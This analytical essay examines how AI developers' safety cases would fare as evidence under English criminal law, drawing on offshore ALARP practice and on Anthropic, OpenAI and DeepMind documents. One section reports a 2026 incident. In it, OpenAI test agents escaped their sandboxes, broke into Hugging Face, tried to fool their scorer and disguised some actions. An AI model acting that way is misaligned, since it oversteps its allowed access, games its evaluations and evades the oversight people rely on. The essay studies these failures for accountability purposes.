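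Writing in 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, since developers already had tests for dangerous capabilities, although experts disagreed about how much the tests proved. An inability argument stops working once a model acquires those capabilities, and there were no well-established methods for arguing from control or trustworthiness. Buhl and colleagues doubted that tests of behaviour would be enough for more advanced models, because a model might change its behaviour to pass. Developers might eventually need evidence from the model's internal workings, which they did not yet understand well enough.

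Inability and control arguments also fare differently in court after a disaster. Suppose a developer argued only that its model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, and then it did. The main claim was false, and the developer has no other precaution to point to, so it can only argue that its tests were reasonable. If the developer had relied on control, its main claim would also have been false, but its safety case would describe the filters, monitors and access limits it put in place, and a jury could judge whether those were reasonable precautions. Any developer relying on inability should work out what would protect people if its tests were wrong, and include that in its safety case.

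Each claim then needs a list of defeaters. In the hospital example, one defeater is that somebody could type a wrong figure into the pharmacy's table of limits. If the author had written that down, they would have had to add the second check or explain why the system didn't need it. People are rarely the best critics of their own arguments, and Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the case.

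Habli and colleagues add "confidence arguments" at the points where the case is most vulnerable. For example, if the whole argument depends on having found every hazard, a confidence argument would explain how the engineers listed the hazards, who reviewed the list and how they keep it current.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared the new literature on frontier AI safety cases with established practice in safety engineering. In one published template, they found evidence offered directly for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a reviewer cannot tell which assumptions to challenge.

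Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, when the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft makers test an engine by throwing birds into it, but they don't conclude that it is safe from that test alone, because its safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to collect evidence from the first design choices until the model's retirement.

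They also want a record of how the developer dealt with each hazard. The developer should eliminate the hazard if it can, reduce the risk if it cannot, and document what it did about the risk that remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

One of their examples concerns knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model picks up some of this knowledge from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but that method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

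The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who did recommend, if only briefly, starting the case during development and updating it after release. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour as confidently as an engineer can calculate how a stronger fan blade changes the chance of failure. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

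In a criminal court, however, the York criticism is stronger, because due diligence concerns what the company did, and most of what a developer does about safety happens before the final tests. A developer that can document two years of sensible decisions has much better evidence of its conduct than one that has only test results from the week before release.

### How offshore operators show that they have done enough

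Offshore operators already have to explain why they did not do more. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* requires an operator to identify every major accident hazard and evaluate the risk. The operator must then consider a range of further measures, analyse how much safety each would add, judge whether each is reasonably practicable, and explain how it is implementing those that are. HSE wrote the principles for regulations made in 2005 and still lists them in its guidance on safety cases.

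The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore regulator, has almost the same steps and specifies that the range should include measures the operator rejected. NOPSEMA warns operators against using the safety case to "sell" their chosen design. One of its examples is an engine room with a carbon dioxide system for putting out fires. The gas could also suffocate the crew, so the operator has to explain why it did not choose an alternative such as high-pressure water mist.

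The Australian regulations do not explicitly require operators to list everything they considered, but NOPSEMA finds it hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is ALARP without mentioning the measures they discarded. The Danish regulator, DWEA, defines an ALARP demonstration as including a description of cases where the operator did not reduce the risk further.

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors, gives four grounds for treating a demonstration as deficient:

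- The management system is unlikely to ensure that the operator complies with the law.
- The audit arrangements are unlikely to achieve their purpose.
- The operator identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions probably have no valid basis.
- Further measures to reduce the risk are reasonably practicable.

The last ground is very close to what a court would ask under section 40. An operator can accurately describe a well-run platform and still fail because an inspector has identified another valve worth fitting.

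Satisfying the regulator is easier than satisfying a court. HSE tells its inspectors that "demonstrate" means "show", not "prove", and that they should rely on professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny. A defendant with a legal burden of proof has to persuade a jury after the prosecution has had the chance to challenge its account.

### Putting a price on a precaution

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views on a pipeline operators' website, expresses gross disproportion as a ratio. A company can leave out a measure if the cost divided by the benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". For a precaution against a single kind of accident, the ratio is:

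cost of the precaution ÷ (fall in probability × loss)

The £1.5 million monitoring system would halve a 1 per cent yearly chance of £200 million in damage, so the ratio of its cost to the expected damage it would prevent in a year is £1.5 million ÷ (0.005 × £200 million) = 1.5.

No formula determines when the ratio becomes gross, and HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

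HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives similar factors. The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, where the risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 where it is close to unacceptable. If a court used these figures, a developer would struggle to justify leaving out the monitor at a ratio of 1.5. At £100 million a year the ratio would be 100, well above any factor HSE has published. However, HSE's figures concern deaths and injuries, and a court might not apply them to financial damage.

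The answer also depends heavily on the probability. HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The monitor's ratio would fall to 0.15 if the real chance of damage were 10 per cent, and rise to 15 if it were 0.1 per cent. HSE therefore expects companies to test how changing the assumptions affects the result, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a precaution.

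For the most extreme AI risks, the ratio can give absurd answers. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a limit of one in ten million a year. At HSE's old figure of about £1 million for each death prevented, 1,000 deaths at that probability amount to an expected loss of £100 a year. Even with a factor of 10, the developer would not have to spend more than £1,000 a year to remove the risk entirely. But a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is one in a thousand a year would add £10,000 a year to the expected loss, a hundred times the original figure.

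Feakins and colleagues notice the opposite problem, which is that the loss appears to be infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because it lets a company stop when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But ALARP does not solve it, since no finite cost can be disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

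Where serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too uncertain to rule a measure out with confidence, HSE takes a precautionary approach instead of relying on calculation. It expects companies to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. NOPSEMA adds that the test is what is reasonably practicable, not what the company can afford. It also rejects what it calls "reverse ALARP", in which an operator removes a protection and argues that the savings outweigh the extra risk. An AI developer that switched off a monitor after release to save computing costs would be making the same argument.

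### Why the rejected precautions matter most

For the hospital system, part of the record might look like this, with invented figures and each death valued at £1 million.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Fall in yearly chance of a death | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check against the manufacturer's maximum | £600 | 0.004 | 0.15 | Adopted |
| Maximum dose shown beside each suggestion | £500 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | Adopted, because the cost is not clearly disproportionate |
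| Pharmacist approves every suggestion | £400,000 | 0.0005 | 800 | Rejected, also because patients in pain would wait longer |

Suppose a patient dies and a prosecution expert testifies that a pharmacist should have approved every dose. Under section 40, a jury that cannot decide whether requiring that approval was reasonably practicable must convict.

Without a record, the developer's engineers would have to explain from memory a decision they may never have made, and the jury would know they had a motive to defend the company. A dated entry gives the jury a calculation to check, although it does not prove that the reasoning was right.

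The record can also hurt the developer. If the entry for the second check read "rejected, would delay launch by a week", the prosecution would show it to the jury. Adopting the precaution is usually a better response to an embarrassing entry than telling engineers to write less, as a cautious lawyer might. Writing less makes more sense when the prosecution bears the burden of proof, because a developer that bears it may be unable to prove its defence with an empty record.

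No company can list every conceivable measure, but a sensible list would cover established good practice, competitors' safeguards, and anything staff or outside reviewers have proposed, since a prosecution expert would probably look in the same places. HSE treats relevant good practice as the minimum, so a developer that departs from it needs an especially good reason.

### Withdrawing the case and signing it

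A safety case can become false as circumstances change. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring whatever the argument depends on. If the case relies on a model refusing 99 per cent of dangerous requests, the developer should track the actual refusal rate after release. The developer should also decide in advance which events require an update to the case, such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement in the model's abilities.

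Offshore law is a useful model for choosing those events. In explaining its new offshore safety regulations, the Australian Government (2024) tied revision of a safety case to the loss or removal of a control that the case identifies as critical to safety. An AI developer could likewise name its critical safeguards and commit to suspending access if one fails.

NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management Guidance Note* (2025) warns that the regulator may withdraw its acceptance if an operator ignores a trigger for revision. A developer without such a regulator has to enforce its own triggers. If one occurs and the developer carries on without revising its safety case, the safety case becomes evidence against the developer.

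The risk owner should sign the safety case and should have the authority to stop the release. The date lets the court see what the company knew when it decided. The developer should also keep every old version, because a jury needs the one in force on the day of the harm.

### A short case or a long one

Directors deciding whether to release a model are more likely to read twenty pages than two thousand, and Buhl and colleagues warn that outsiders may struggle to scrutinise a long, technical case. But Habli and colleagues expect more detail where a system is more critical, novel or uncertain, and a frontier model can be all three. A reverse burden of proof also encourages length, since the prosecution may focus on the one precaution the document omits.

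Under HSE's offshore principles, a safety case must present its main arguments clearly and succinctly, with enough supporting detail to make them convincing. It must also be self-contained. An operator may refer to other documents for background, but the case itself must include every essential part of the argument.

An AI developer could meet that standard with a short main document and long annexes that are formally part of the case. The annexes would hold the full test results, the list of hazards and the complete record of precautions. The main document should still include the rejected precautions that came closest to being worthwhile, because directors most need to examine those decisions before they sign. If those precautions appear only deep in the annexes, the company may be able to prove that an engineer considered them, but not that anyone with the power to delay the release did.

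## What AI developers write now before releasing a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety documents around the release of a model. None of them appears to follow all eight drafting steps above, and only some of the documents contain an argument that the risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic comes closest to writing a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, only the misalignment section of the 186-page report sets out its argument formally.

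That section makes eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. It then argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if these claims were wrong. The argument combines inability, trustworthiness and control.

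The safeguards support some claims better than others. If a model were severely misaligned in all settings and Anthropic had not noticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would mitigate catastrophic harm. The argument about that danger therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which Habli and colleagues would call a confidence argument. A section on limitations works as a list of defeaters, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

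Anthropic's risk report covers models that the company has not released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz also objects that the report covers events only up to 15 July, a long gap when models change so quickly.

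Anthropic updates its conclusions in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that, for alignment, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low", and gave recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the November card again states its assessment as a change from earlier ones. A jury would have to read several documents to find out what Anthropic believed on a given day, whereas HSE requires an offshore safety case to be self-contained.

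A safety argument can be clear but poorly supported. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

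### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections in response.

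This is a claim about what the model can do, not an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI connects the two through its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. That rule explains why OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards, but not why the ones it chose were strong enough.

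The system card includes a dated log of changes, which would be useful in court. In the 22 September entry, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added new results for the model. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, but a safety engineer would still ask whether tests of the model in shorter sessions apply to an agent that runs continuously.

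### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind (2025) uses the term "safety case" itself, and defined it in announcing version 2.0 of its safety framework as an assessable argument that severe risks from a model's critical capabilities have been "minimised to an acceptable level". A corporate governance body reviews the argument and must approve it before general release.

The company has revised the framework twice since then. Version 3.0, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked" capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

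Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, calls the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little past data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise. A developer that admits this uncertainty can hardly rely on the same estimates to show that a precaution was not worth taking.

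The company has also published an argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share. The argument is unusually explicit about its structure and some of the ways it could fail. Even so, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found new concerns that materially affected its scope, which they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives.

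| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Risk report, August 2026 | System card for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Framework, version 3.1, with reports on individual models |
| Top claim | Yes, a level of risk for each danger | Leads with a level of capability | Yes, where a model needs a safety case |
| Central words | "low rather than very low" | "meets our Critical threshold" | "minimised to an acceptable level" |
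| Argument | Eight numbered claims on misalignment, less formal elsewhere | Stronger safeguards because of greater capability | Explicit in the scheming case |
| Evidence | Alignment tests, experience with earlier models, monitoring | Tests of capability and alignment | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| Scope | Includes unreleased models, up to a set date | The released model, with later additions | General release, and some large internal deployments |
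| Rejected precautions | No section for them | No systematic record | No systematic record |

The last row would worry a defence lawyer most, especially under a defence like section 40.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does give one general reason for not adopting some safeguards alone, because they do much less good for society unless the whole industry adopts them. This could be a real argument under *Edwards*, since a new safeguard would remove less risk for the same cost if a criminal could get the same help from a competitor's model. But the developer would have to make the argument for a particular safeguard, with evidence about its competitors. The argument would also be little use if the harm came from the developer's own agent breaking into somebody's computers.

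### What the law requires in writing

Only the European Union has rules that call for something like a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

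Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the European market. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and give the safety margins used. It must also state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the developer decided to proceed. These elements are close to the main claim, argument and withdrawal conditions of a safety case. However, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and, unlike an offshore operator, can go ahead before a regulator has accepted its report.

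California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. With each new frontier model, large developers must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must follow their own frameworks and not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act does not require them to argue that the risks they found are acceptable.

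New York has copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also review the framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

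New York's version is therefore also a disclosure law, but it could become more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the Act.

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The December deadlines do not require a written argument about risk, but auditors will need material to examine, so the deadlines may lead companies to write more down.

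A developer could meet every American requirement without writing down why it thought a model was safe enough. If prosecutors charged the developer, its European model report might be its best record of that reasoning.

### A break-in during an internal test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

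A safety case for a public release would almost certainly not have covered this. Most of the activity came from agents running on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release would have prompted a safety case for it. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a sound safety case for customers' use of that model would not have applied, because the test ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses for its customers.

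Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, makes a similar point about outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The disclosure laws have much the same gap. California treats a model as deployed only once the developer makes it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the break-in was far below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The European model report also depends on the developer putting the model on the market. Slabe's proposed offence would count internal use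 as deployment, so a developer could face prosecution over a system even if none of these laws had required a model-specific report.

Anthropic's August report has a wider scope, with sections on sandboxing and monitoring during training and testing. But Anthropic had similar trouble. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A faulty configuration in a contractor's test environment let the models reach the internet. Covering internal tests in a safety case only helps if somebody checks that the test environment matches its description.

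### What OpenAI knew and what it left switched off

OpenAI had several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that as early as late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it.

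On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs after the agents' activity caused an outage. It restarted the tests two days later. The managers handling the response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Agents then found a new way out, and the main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

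A safety case for the test could have prevented some of this confusion. Its main claim might have been that no agent could reach a computer outside the sandbox, and its withdrawal condition might have been any sign that one had. The observation in late May would then have required withdrawing the case and stopping the tests until somebody with authority approved a new case. Without such a rule, whoever was on call had to make the decision in June.

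OpenAI also had a precaution that it did not use on the cybersecurity tests, a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already using this system to monitor many training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later calculated that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

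A prosecutor would ask why OpenAI didn't extend its monitoring system to the test. The test's purpose explains only part of the omission. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and a filter that refused dangerous requests would have spoiled the result. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person would not have interfered with the measurement unless somebody stopped the run. OpenAI already used the system elsewhere, so the burden of extending it was probably small compared with the risk.

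OpenAI could argue that its calculation relies on hindsight, because it concerns the monitor as it stood in late August, after investigators had used what they learned from the break-in to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Under *Edwards*, a court would have to ask what the July version would have caught. OpenAI could also argue that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. This second defence is much stronger for the first escape in May than for the break-in in July.

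OpenAI now requires the monitor for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer could easily include either rule in a safety case as a critical safeguard, and a future jury would expect the developer to have records showing that staff followed it.

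### What outside evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

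METR and OpenAI explain the agents' behaviour somewhat differently. OpenAI says a primary cause was that agents were looking online for answers to their test questions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both findings may be correct, but a company relying on such transcripts in court would need to explain the difference.

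METR's investigation had limits that would matter at a trial. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, and METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. METR was studying the agents' behaviour, while a court would be more interested in why the staff let the tests continue.

Outside evaluators have gained better terms since then, at least formally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a newer arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's and removes the veto. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights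 to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different assignment (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, including during internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will have people on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

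| Evaluators | What they can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part (Anthropic made no redactions) |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, during six days on site | Redact any non-public information |
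| METR at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | What each agreed assignment covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks OpenAI may be right that the pilot meets the company's commitments under the White House accord.

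Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluators can describe what is missing. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. METR had a similar right in August, and reported that OpenAI had limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. With that information, a jury can at least tell an evaluator that looked for a problem and found nothing from one that could not look.

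Evaluators also depend on companies inviting them back. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model access for its experiments. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents had influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a prosecutor cross-examining one of its investigators would probably start with that admission.

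## Putting the safety case before the court

A safety case can persuade a jury only if the court admits it as evidence. English criminal courts prefer witnesses to documents because lawyers can question witnesses. A developer that wants to rely on a document needs a legal basis for admitting it, and that basis depends on what the developer wants the document to prove.

### One document, three uses

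Hearsay is a statement made outside the witness box and offered to prove that its contents are true. English criminal courts admit it only under an exception. The rules are in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, *Part 11 Evidence*, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Hearsay* explains them to prosecutors.

The Court of Appeal set out a method for deciding whether a document is hearsay in *R v Twist* (2011). The judge identifies the fact that the party wants to prove and asks whether the document contains a statement of that fact. If it does, the judge asks whether the writer wanted somebody to believe the statement or act on it. The document is hearsay only if both answers are yes, so it can be hearsay when used to prove one fact but not another.

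Take the line in the invented hospital safety case reporting that the checking program blocked all 4,000 excessive doses.

| What the developer wants to prove | Is it hearsay? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers had the test result when they approved the release | No, because the line is about the test, not the managers | Evidence of who received the document, and when |
| Engineers ran the test and got that result | Yes | The exception for business documents, or an engineer who was there |
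| The system was safe enough for adult wards | Yes, and it is also an opinion | Somebody qualified to give that opinion |

The first use is the easiest. In one CPS example, a man charged with possessing ammunition said that terrorists had captured and threatened him. The court could hear what they had said to him because he needed to prove only that they had made the threats. Similarly, even a report of a badly flawed test can help explain why managers approved a release.

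For the second use, section 117 of the Act admits a statement in a document that somebody created or received in the course of their work. The person who supplied the information must have had, or be likely to have had, personal knowledge of it, and everyone who passed it on must have received it through their work. A judge can exclude the document if its contents, its source or the way it was produced makes it unreliable. The CPS warns its lawyers that they have no other way to keep out a defence business document, and that the test favours admission.

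Section 117 helps less with the third use, because it covers only what a witness could have told the court in person. Ordinary witnesses may not give opinions, and "safe enough" is an opinion. The developer can therefore prove fairly easily what it believed, but needs an expert to support the main claim of its safety case.

Machines produce much of the evidence in an AI safety case. According to HSE's *Exceptions to the hearsay rule*, purely mechanical evidence such as CCTV footage is not hearsay. But if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on it must prove that the information was accurate. If software scored the 4,000 results against the pharmacy's table of limits, the developer would have to prove that the table was accurate. It is less clear how these rules apply to a paragraph drafted by a language model. The developer could probably solve this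 problem by having an employee check the paragraph and adopt it as their own.

### Who speaks to the document

A developer does not have to call a witness to explain how it compiled the safety case, because a court can infer from the document itself that it meets the conditions for admission. Relying on the document alone would still be unwise, because the judge will remind jurors that nobody has cross-examined the writer, and the prosecution may attack an absent writer's credibility, including with anything inconsistent they wrote elsewhere. HSE notes that the same applies to everyone who supplied or received the information, so if thirty people contributed to a safety case, prosecutors can search all their old messages for inconsistencies.

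The most useful witness is the risk owner who signed the safety case. That person can tell the jury what they read, what they asked, and why they accepted the remaining risk. The engineers who ran the tests can testify about the data.

American federal courts have a similar exception, Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but it requires the company to make and keep such records as a regular practice. Somebody with knowledge of the matters recorded must also have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time they occurred. A developer's first safety case might therefore be harder to admit in an American court than in an English one. However, the American rule expressly covers opinions.

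### Before the harm and after it

In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to defend itself with an account of a crossing accident that the train driver had given it two days afterwards. The US Supreme Court refused to admit the account, reasoning that such reports were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains.

Section 117 makes a similar distinction. If someone prepared a document for a criminal investigation, or for current or contemplated criminal proceedings, its source must also either be unavailable, for example because they have died or are too frightened to testify, or be someone who cannot reasonably be expected to remember the matter. A safety argument that engineers reconstruct after a criminal investigation begins will usually fail this test, since the engineers are available and remember the events. They can still testify, but the jury will know that they worked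 out their account after learning what went wrong.

A prosecutor might argue that every safety case written under a reverse-burden offence is preparation for a trial. That argument looks weak if nobody had been hurt when the document was written and managers used it to decide whether to release the system. It would be much stronger against a second version that lawyers commissioned for the courtroom and managers never read.

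An early document also supports the witnesses. Engineers can use it to refresh their memories if they probably remembered the events significantly better when they wrote it. If the prosecutor suggests that an engineer invented an explanation after the accident, the developer can produce the earlier statement.

All of this depends on proving when the safety case was written. A date typed on the cover page proves little. A version-control system that logs every change, with its author and time, is better evidence, and a copy that an outside body received before the release is better still. Developers send model reports to the EU's AI Office, and these could serve this purpose.

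### Drafts and dissent

Suppose the third draft of the hospital safety case rated the danger of a wrong entry in the pharmacy's table as "moderate", and the fourth draft, two days before launch, rated it as "low". The two drafts would be excellent evidence of due diligence if engineers had added a second check in between. But if only the rating had changed, the prosecutor would ask who wanted it lowered.

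Suppose an engineer had emailed the risk owner to say that nobody should rely on the table. The prosecution could use the email to prove that the risk owner received a warning, without an exception to the hearsay rule. The CPS describes a murder trial in which prosecutors used a letter as evidence of the accused's state of mind. He had kept the letter, which complained that nobody had avenged an earlier killing. To use the email as proof that the table was unreliable, the prosecution would need section 117, but a work email would usually qualify.

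The developer's best protection is a written reply showing who considered the warning, what they checked and why they went ahead. Deleting the warning email would be foolish and possibly criminal. A file without any disagreement might not impress a jury either, because jurors could conclude that nobody had looked for problems.

### What the developer can keep back

Legal privilege lets a client keep certain communications secret, even from a criminal court. It covers confidential legal advice and documents created for the dominant purpose of litigation that the client reasonably expects. A safety case written to inform a release decision is neither, even if a lawyer is copied in.

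The leading case is *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), in which the widow of a railway worker killed in a collision asked for the railway's internal accident report. The railway had prepared the report partly for its lawyers and partly to prevent another accident. The House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

The more a document looks like preparation for a trial, the easier it is to keep secret under privilege and the harder it is to use as evidence under section 117. A developer can still get confidential legal advice about its safety case, but if it tells the jury that its lawyers approved the release, it may have to reveal what they wrote.

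Part I of the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* governs disclosure between the prosecution and the defence. Prosecutors must hand over material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. The accused in a Crown Court trial must outline its defence in advance, but has no general duty to volunteer damaging documents. This gives a developer limited protection, because investigators can obtain warrants and court orders for documents before the trial.

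Trade secrets are not privileged. English courts have long accepted that they can sit in private where publicity would destroy a valuable secret, and a judge might do the same for test results that would help somebody make a weapon. The jury still has to see whatever the developer relies on. A developer that blacks out the results of its filter tests gives the jury no reason to believe the filter works. It would do better to show the jury the full results and ask the judge to exclude the public while they are discussed.

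### Experts who work for the accused

The CPS's *Expert Evidence* states that an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying them. Experts must also disclose conflicts of interest and any fee that depends on the verdict. These requirements are awkward for frontier AI because many of the people who understand a model best work for the company that built it.

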